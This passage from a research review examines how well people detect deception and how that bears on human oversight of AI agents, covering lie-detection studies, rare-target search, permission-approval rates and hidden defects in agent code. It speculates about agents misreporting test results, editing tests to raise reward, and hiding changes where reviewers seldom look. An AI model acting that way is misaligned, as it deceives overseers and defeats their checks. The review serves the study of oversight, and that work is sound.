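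The comparison is imprecise because it includes only 16 highly motivated groups. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that high motivation could lower a formula's accuracy by up to about three percentage points or raise it by up to about six. Even a six-point gain would be much smaller than the difference between 54% accuracy in typical experiments and about 70% in the studies of suspects and appeals.

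An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues, cited by Wright Whelan and colleagues, found that some individual signs of deception were more pronounced when speakers were highly motivated or were lying about wrongdoing. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. Porter and ten Brinke suggested that serious lies might produce different signs from trivial ones. If so, formulas could work equally well on both kinds, but a judge who learned the signs from trivial lies might look for the wrong ones in a murder case.

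Hartwig and Bond estimate that a typical formula like the one for RogueAI, fitted to cases with known answers, would classify about 68% of new messages correctly. Most human judges therefore fail to use much of the evidence they have, and more evidence would not necessarily make them more accurate.

Bond and DePaulo also found that human judges were no better at detecting lies when speakers were more motivated, even though the highly motivated speakers included suspects in serious crimes. Speakers who badly wanted judges to believe them seemed more deceptive, whether they were lying or telling the truth. This effect was strongest when judges had access to nonverbal behaviour. It raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a study of liars alone would wrongly suggest that high stakes make lies easier to detect.

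Hartwig and Bond think pressure may affect liars and honest speakers in much the same way, an idea they call context overshadowing and attribute to Vrij. If so, raising the stakes makes everyone look nervous and doesn't help the judge identify who is lying.

### Promises on a game show

Large sums of money did not make deception obvious on *Golden Balls*, a British game show. In its final round, two contestants talked for about 20 seconds, then each secretly chose to split or steal a prize. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Almost all contestants said they would split, but 46% stole.

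In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) used conversations involving 430 contestants playing for an average prize of more than £13,000. They asked 615 people to watch 20 conversations each and estimate how likely one of the contestants was to steal. One randomly chosen estimate could earn a $5 bonus, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

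The viewers were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as someone who trusted every contestant would have been (54%). Their AUROC was 0.53, so they could tell who would steal only slightly better than guessing. They did no better when they learned each contestant's choice after making their estimate, or when the researchers watched them in a laboratory. Another group, who watched with the sound off, had an AUROC of 0.49.

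An algorithm classified 65.6% of clips correctly, with an AUROC of 0.71, when tested on clips that were not in its training data. It used the contestants' words, voices and facial expressions, but also their age and the size of the prize, so not all of its advantage came from detecting signs of deception. Contestants were more likely to steal when the prize was larger. Knowing that the stakes are high can therefore help a judge estimate how likely deception is, even if individual liars show no signs of it.

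The contestants' facial expressions don't fit well with the leakage hypothesis. Those who looked more scared were less likely to steal, perhaps because they were afraid of losing the money to the other person. This evidence is limited because the software could classify expressions in only 56% of the frames on average.

Also, some contestants who stole after promising to split may not have been lying when they promised. They chose after the conversation, so they could have meant the promise and then changed their minds. In those cases, judges had no lie to detect.

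The table shows how much accuracy varied between studies in which the speakers had a lot at stake.

| What judges watched | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Police interviews with suspects, five studies | Police | 64% to 72% |
| Appeals about relatives, Wright Whelan and colleagues | Police | 72% |
| The same appeals | Students | 68% |
| Appeals about relatives, Vrij and Mann | Police | About chance |
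| Traffic stops, Carlucci and colleagues | Students | 63% |
| The same traffic stops | Police | 60% |
| Game show, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Online and laboratory viewers | 53.5% |

The game-show viewers and Vrij and Mann's officers did worse than they should have if high stakes reliably exposed liars. Much of the variation must come from other factors, such as what judges knew about the case or which recordings the researchers chose.

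### Warnings before and after the video

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then tested whether the algorithm could help people. In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips. Some of them saw flags on four clips, two indicating that the contestant was very likely to steal and two that the contestant was very unlikely to. Three of the four were correct, but participants did not know this. One group saw each flag before the clip, another saw it afterwards, and a third saw no flags. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

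| Clip | No flags shown | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as very likely to steal | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Flagged as very unlikely to steal | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Never flagged | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Only flags shown beforehand clearly improved accuracy. People who saw these flags were also about three percentage points more accurate on other clips, even before their first flag, so a little of their advantage was probably luck. Most of the rest came from the warnings about stealing.

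Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias. People who see a flag first may look for evidence that supports it, while people who have already formed an opinion compare the flag with that opinion and give it less weight. Of those who saw flags first, 71% said they had followed the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. Both groups spent about the same time on each clip, so the early flags don't seem to have made people lazy.

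Even with early flags, people judged only about 64% of flagged clips correctly, although they could have reached 75% by copying the flags. They may have trusted the flags too little because they thought only about 60% were correct.

Early advice can also make people more confident in a mistake, as may have happened to Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. An early warning is therefore most useful when it is much more accurate than the judge, as it was for the game-show viewers. Judges who can check the evidence themselves may do better if they reach their own verdict first, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did.

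### When missing a lie costs more than an accusation

Payoffs can shift a judge's threshold without improving sensitivity, but *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that high stakes for the judge can improve sensitivity too. According to its tipping point framework, people unconsciously register many lies but usually stay unaware of them, because accusing someone can damage a relationship or the accuser's reputation. When believing a lie would be worse for them than making an accusation, the information becomes conscious and they report the deception.

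The researchers' evidence includes both unconscious reactions, such as a drop in skin temperature when people watch someone lie, and what people say openly. In one experiment, participants in a group activity did not suspect that there was a traitor among them. When they were told afterwards, 66% identified the right person. The researchers think this is because accusing someone had fewer downsides once the group had broken up. But participants had also just learned that a traitor existed, and naming the most suspicious person is much easier than suspecting a traitor without any prompting.

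They also cite experiments in which people thought about their own death, which should make them more alert to threats. Among people who had read that honesty is important to society, those who also thought about death detected 58% of lies, compared with 49% for those who did not. However, thinking about death may just have made them readier to call any statement a lie, which would also have led them to misjudge more true statements. Another experiment provides somewhat better evidence, because thinking about death raised the accuracy of highly trusting people from 51.6% to 57.4%. But thinking about death does not make the consequences of a wrong verdict any worse, so neither experiment varied the judge's stakes directly.

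The framework's proponents also have to explain why Porter and colleagues' highly motivated judges did worse. They say that rewards and appeals to intelligence make people think consciously, which keeps them from using their unconscious knowledge, while threats let them use it. A judge who could lose a job over a missed lie has reason both to feel threatened and to think hard, and the framework doesn't clearly predict which would matter more. Many of its predictions also had not been tested directly when they proposed it, including that hunger, lack of sleep or a gun pointed at the judge would improve lie detection.

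Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, doubt that people have this hidden knowledge at all. In one of the main experiments behind the idea, participants briefly saw photographs of people they had watched lying or telling the truth, and then sorted words about honesty and deception. Participants' reaction times differed slightly depending on whether the photograph showed a liar or an honest speaker, but a later analysis of the same data found that these times could not identify liars better than chance. Distracting people before they judged who was lying had also seemed to improve their accuracy, supposedly by letting the unconscious work undisturbed, but a larger experiment failed to reproduce this.

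Another argument for unconscious detection came from studies in which researchers asked people whether a speaker was thinking hard or seemed tense, without mentioning lies. The answers sometimes separated liars from honest speakers better than direct judgments about lying did. Street and Vadillo reply that this happens only when the researcher has chosen a useful sign for people to rate. They cite a review in which the indirect judgments were less accurate than direct ones in about 80% of the studies.

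These objections don't undermine the framework's more modest claims. Accusing someone has negative social consequences, and people probably voice less suspicion than they feel. A judge who keeps quiet about a suspicion to avoid giving offence would report more deception if missing it had worse consequences. But there is little evidence that the judge's suspicions would become more accurate.

ten Brinke and colleagues acknowledge that changing costs may shift judges' readiness to accuse, and they want future research to examine this. They also suggest that police officers, who often face serious consequences for missing a lie, may have gone past the point where higher costs help and become biased towards seeing lies. A fair test would give randomly chosen judges a real penalty for missing a lie, and then compare their d' and thresholds with those of judges who face no penalty.

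### From frightened liars to language models

None of these studies used an AI system as the deceiver, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. Researchers have not established that language models have anything like the fear that supposedly gives human liars away. A chatbot's text lacks vocal cues such as trembling, and hedging does not show that the model is anxious. The lying chatbot in RogueAI hedged more than the honest one, but nothing in the game threatened it with serious consequences.

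A model might write differently if its instructions said that the developers would delete it for lying. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to a model told to lie and to one told to be honest. They would need both because the warning might change the honest model's writing just as much, as pressure can affect innocent suspects. If only the lying model began to contradict itself, judges would have a useful new sign of deception, but it would not show that the model was afraid.

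The closest equivalent to motivation in a language model may be training that rewards it for being believed. There is no obvious reason why such training would produce nervous mistakes, and it could remove the signs that people recognise. Consistent with this, motivated liars in the 1983 experiment by DePaulo and colleagues were harder to catch when judges had only their words. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with rewards for approval, though flaws in that training make the result weak evidence about other models.

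Accusing a chatbot of lying may also have fewer social consequences than accusing a person, since there is no friendship to lose. The tipping point framework therefore implies that people should find it easier to report their suspicions about chatbots. But the RogueAI players did only about as well as typical judges of human liars. The two tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't suggest that people have accurate suspicions about chatbots that they are too polite to voice.

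Contradictions and checkable falsehoods are more promising signs of deception because they don't depend on the deceiver's emotions. If an AI agent reports that a program passed all its tests and the log shows two failures, the report is false however much the agent had at stake. But a capable deceiver might avoid claims that anyone can check.

Knowing what an AI system gains from deception could also help people decide where to look for it, just as the size of the prize helped predict who would steal. Suppose a company rewards an agent during training for passing tests, and the agent can edit those tests. Reviewers should first check whether the agent altered the tests, since doing so could increase its reward.

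## How far do low-stakes results carry over to real oversight?

People hired to check a company's AI agents may be right more or less often than judges in a typical deception study, who are right 54% of the time, because they will probably see far fewer lies and will have tools and responsibilities that the judges lacked. In the table, "overstates" means that people at work would probably do worse than the study suggests, and "understates" means that they would probably do better.

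| Condition | Typical study | Working oversight | What the study probably does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Half the cases are deceptive | Deception is probably rare | Overstates the hit rate and the value of a flag | Strong for searching images, untested for AI deception |
| Warning | Judges know they are looking for lies | Reviewers often have no reason to suspect a case | Overstates | One large test and some studies of shoppers |
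| Length of shift | About an hour | Hours a day, for months | Overstates for routine approvals | Mixed |
| Time per case | A minute or so | A moment for a command, hours for an audit | Could do either | Weak |
| Tools | None | Logs, tests, automatic monitors | Understates | Moderate |
| Questions | Usually none | Often possible | Understates, if the questions are good | A few experiments |
| Feedback | Usually none | Late or never | Makes little difference, but studies with feedback overstate | Moderate |
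| Accountability | None | A mistake can harm the reviewer or others | Unclear | Mostly interviews |
| Cost of false alarms | None | Delays and wasted investigations | Overstates the hit rate | Mostly inference |

### What a flag means when deception is rare

Nobody knows how often AI systems deceive the people who use them at work, but it is surely much less than half the time. The base rate determines how much an accusation is worth. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged case is deceptive is

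b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F]

Bond and DePaulo's typical judge has a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. The table shows what would happen if this judge reviewed 10,000 cases.

| | Half are deceptive | One in a hundred is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive cases flagged | 2,350 | 47 |
| Deceptive cases missed | 2,650 | 53 |
| Honest cases flagged | 1,950 | 3,861 |
| Honest cases passed | 3,050 | 6,039 |
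| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 61% |

If one case in a hundred were deceptive, anyone who followed up the judge's flags would investigate about 82 honest cases for every deceptive one. A flag would raise the chance that a case is deceptive from 1% to only 1.2%, and a pass would lower it to 0.9%. Because typical judges recognise truths better than lies and nearly all the cases would be honest, accuracy would still rise to 61%, but a reviewer who approved every case unread would be 99% accurate.

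Few workplaces could investigate thousands of false alarms, so reviewers would have to flag fewer cases. If the same judge raised the threshold for flagging until the false-alarm rate was 5%, the hit rate would fall to about 7%, and still only about 1.5% of flags would be correct. At the same false-alarm rate, a judge with a d' of 2 would catch 64% of the deceptive cases, and about one flag in nine would be correct.

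### Rare targets in scans and luggage

People become less ready to report something as it becomes rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted their thresholds about as much as novices did. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report larger shifts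 and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

One explanation that Caruso and colleagues describe involves two thresholds: how much an object must look like the target before the searcher reports it, and how long the searcher keeps looking before giving up. Both could matter in AI oversight. A reviewer who has read a hundred agent logs that contained no deception may dismiss an odd entry in the next one, or stop reading before reaching it.

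*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether rarity affects experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1% of cases there showed cancer during that period. None of the radiologists reported noticing the added cases. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

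The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%, compared with 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. These rates imply a higher threshold for reporting cancer in the clinic. They also imply a lower d', the measure of how well the radiologists distinguished cancers from non-cancers (1.4, compared with 1.8), but with only 50 cancers that difference could easily be due to chance.

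The rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings, since the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. If anything, this should have made them less careful, because no patient depended on their answers. Yet the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where more was at stake.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports the opposite result. Nine experienced radiologists did better in the clinic than when they later read the same mammograms in a laboratory, and their scores varied less from one radiologist to another in the clinic. That study used the clinic's original decisions, so the clinical scores may have depended on which cases the researchers selected. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by having the clinic read every inserted case afresh. Still, the two careful comparisons disagree, which is a reason not to assume that experts always do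 worse at work than in a laboratory.

All the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined involved searching images, and a lie in a chatbot's report is harder to define than a tumour. Rarity may also have a different effect when reviewers never learn whether they were right. Feedback after every case increased the shift towards answering "nothing there", presumably because people kept seeing how rare targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, as clear examples became scarce, people instead began to count borderline ones. An overseer who rarely sees a serious deception might similarly start to flag harmless exaggerations.

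Rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets more quickly and accurately than equal rewards did, but rarity affected performance more than reward when the two conflicted. Intrinsic motivation (wanting to do well for its own sake) also reduced the effect in the study named after that finding. Since rarity mainly changes the threshold, these incentives may work by moving it back, which would also produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies, of which only one worked. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased false alarms.

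### Long shifts

Psychologists have worried about long shifts since Mackworth's 1948 laboratory experiments, in which people detected fewer brief signals as time went on (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Fatigue could explain this, but so could a rising threshold for reporting a signal. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who think the threshold accounts for much of the decline.

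The largest study of people at work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline. It analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 cases read without a 20-minute break. Recalls for further tests fell from 4.7% of women at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, mostly because the experts raised fewer false alarms. They also became faster, and the median case took 36 seconds.

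These experts set their own pace, took breaks when they liked and had no other task. Someone who supervises a coding agent while trying to finish a project has none of these advantages, and the timing of interruptions depends on the agent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four other studies of people at work, and their results were inconsistent. In one, from Norway, radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

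### Hidden defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave its 36 participants many of the advantages of real oversight. Each participant supervised a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. They could read and edit its code, run their own tests and ask it questions, with no strict time limit. Before submitting each task, they had to pass automatic checks, and the researchers had warned them that these covered only basic functions.

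On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the last two, it contained a hidden defect that the checks did not catch. In one of these, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure reflects the defects the researchers chose as much as the people looking for them. In 79% of the cases they missed, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

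In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the automatic ones, but many of these extra checks could not have revealed the defect.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off came when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge would have shown nothing wrong, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero and was not. In five cases, the result that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not realise what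 it meant.

Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. It fits the earlier evidence that subject knowledge helps people find substantive errors. Experience with AI agents had no clear relation to success.

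Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. More of their checks were relevant in the second round, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and so may discovering that the tasks contained traps, as one participant told the researchers. Overseers who seldom learn what they missed probably wouldn't improve so quickly.

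Seeing the agent fail may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people.

The researchers had planted the errors, and the agent was not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive agent could hide its changes where reviewers seldom look or describe its work misleadingly, which would probably make the changes harder to find. On the other hand, a lie about what the agent has done may contradict its log, a clue that reviewers don't get from an honest defect.

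### An agent on manipulative websites

In another experiment, the deception came from websites, and the agent was a possible victim. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built shopping, video and social media sites that each contained one "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures users, such as hiding important terms or pre-ticking a box that shares the user's data. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing another eight. They could pause or stop the recordings. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

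Averaged across the 16 kinds of trick, people avoided 72% when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. According to the paper's text, avoidance improved for 14 kinds, but its table shows improvement for 10, no change for 4 that everyone avoided in both conditions, and a decline for 2. For forced registration, which makes an optional account look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

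Operator itself was partly responsible for the good results. In an earlier phase without human oversight, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, participants averaged 54% with the agent and 33% without it. The improvement is encouraging, but only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition.

People avoided more tricks when overseeing the agent, but not because they recognised more of them. They reported noticing a dark pattern slightly less often, and several looked only at the item the agent had selected. They often stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. Every website contained a trick, so someone who stopped every task would have had a perfect score. In ordinary use, where most websites may be harmless, such caution would waste much of the agent's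 work.

### How often users approve what agents ask

Companies that sell coding agents have records of real oversight. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. In its own survey, 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

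If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are failing. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding exercise and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

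The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. An automatic classifier that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for these requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject requests, about 3% of the time, their d' would be about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.5. They would then be better at telling safe commands from unsafe ones than typical judges are at telling truths from lies, but far less ready to object. The assumption is crude, because users also reject safe commands that they don't want.

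The testers had nothing of their own to lose, unlike a developer whose files an agent might delete. But developers also seem to pay little attention to agents' requests in their own projects. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more problems.

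Many users limit permission requests or avoid them altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users who skip these checks may still be watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They evidently read these plans, though they may reject one because they dislike it rather than because it is unsafe.

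### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people gradually get worse at supervising agents as they do it. The user has to pursue a goal while checking an agent that produces more material than anyone can follow. Most of the agent's work is acceptable, so the user gets used to approving it. The user also does less of the work and loses the skill needed to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of skill an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get the least practice with the systems that most need an expert when they fail.

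Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make the agents worse. Companies often train models on people's reactions, so a model could learn from these approvals that flawed work is acceptable. The researchers recommend rotating overseers, preserving time for unaided work and designing agents to make people stop and think at important moments.

A one-hour experiment may overstate how well the same people would do after a year. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this from 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approvals of code written by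 people fell over roughly the same months.

But Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code had improved. The evidence for lost skill is also indirect, since much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. In the experiment with hidden defects, people who frequently delegated work to agents did no worse than those who seldom did. The evidence therefore supports habituation to routine approvals better than it supports a general loss of ability. Testing for such a loss would take a study of many months.

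### Are laboratory results too pessimistic?

Professionals have tools, time and responsibility, so low-stakes studies may make oversight look worse than it is. AI checkers helped the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, and asking questions helped the federal agents in Levine and colleagues' study. But tools don't guarantee success. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could run any test they liked and still missed most hidden defects, and auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study did little better than chance at recognising sabotaged research.

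The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but fixing it also takes time. Workplaces don't always allow more time than studies do. A reviewer with thousands of cases may have even less than the 36 seconds typically spent on a mammogram.

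Responsibility is the least tested of the three. In interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they check important work more carefully, and one said the experimental tasks "felt low stakes". They may therefore check more carefully in a serious job than they did in the study. But people may overestimate their own diligence, and several participants also said they check less when they are in a hurry, as people with serious jobs often are. Responsibility also doesn't always make up for other disadvantages, as with the radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic.

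### Are they too optimistic?

Participants in most studies know that they are looking for lies, and they find many. There is fairly strong evidence that this inflates the hit rate. When targets are rare, people searching pictures miss more of them, even if they are experts. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command when nobody had told them to expect one, and most of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers never suspected a chatbot that was promoting sponsored books.

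It is less clear that these conditions make people worse at telling deceptive cases from honest ones. In Caruso and colleagues' review, rarity changed the threshold but left d' much the same. If this holds for deception, a laboratory study could reasonably estimate an overseer's d' for similar material, but not the share of deceptive cases the overseer would catch. One overseer could catch half of them and another with the same d' almost none, depending on how rare deception is and how much trouble a false alarm causes.

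How well laboratory results carry over therefore depends heavily on the type of oversight. Someone who approves an agent's commands while doing other work would probably catch much less deception than laboratory hit rates suggest. A specialist who audits a few suspicious cases with full access to the records may do better than a student watching videos of strangers.

Companies could measure reviewers' performance directly by planting known cases in their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did. Airport security routinely does this with simulated weapons. About 100 planted deceptions would be enough to estimate a team's hit rate to within ten percentage points. If one case in a hundred were planted, this would take 10,000 reviews. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the company would also have to check a sample of the ordinary cases that reviewers flagged. It could test whether pay improves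 oversight under working conditions by offering a randomly chosen group of reviewers a bonus for correct verdicts on the planted cases, with a penalty for false alarms.
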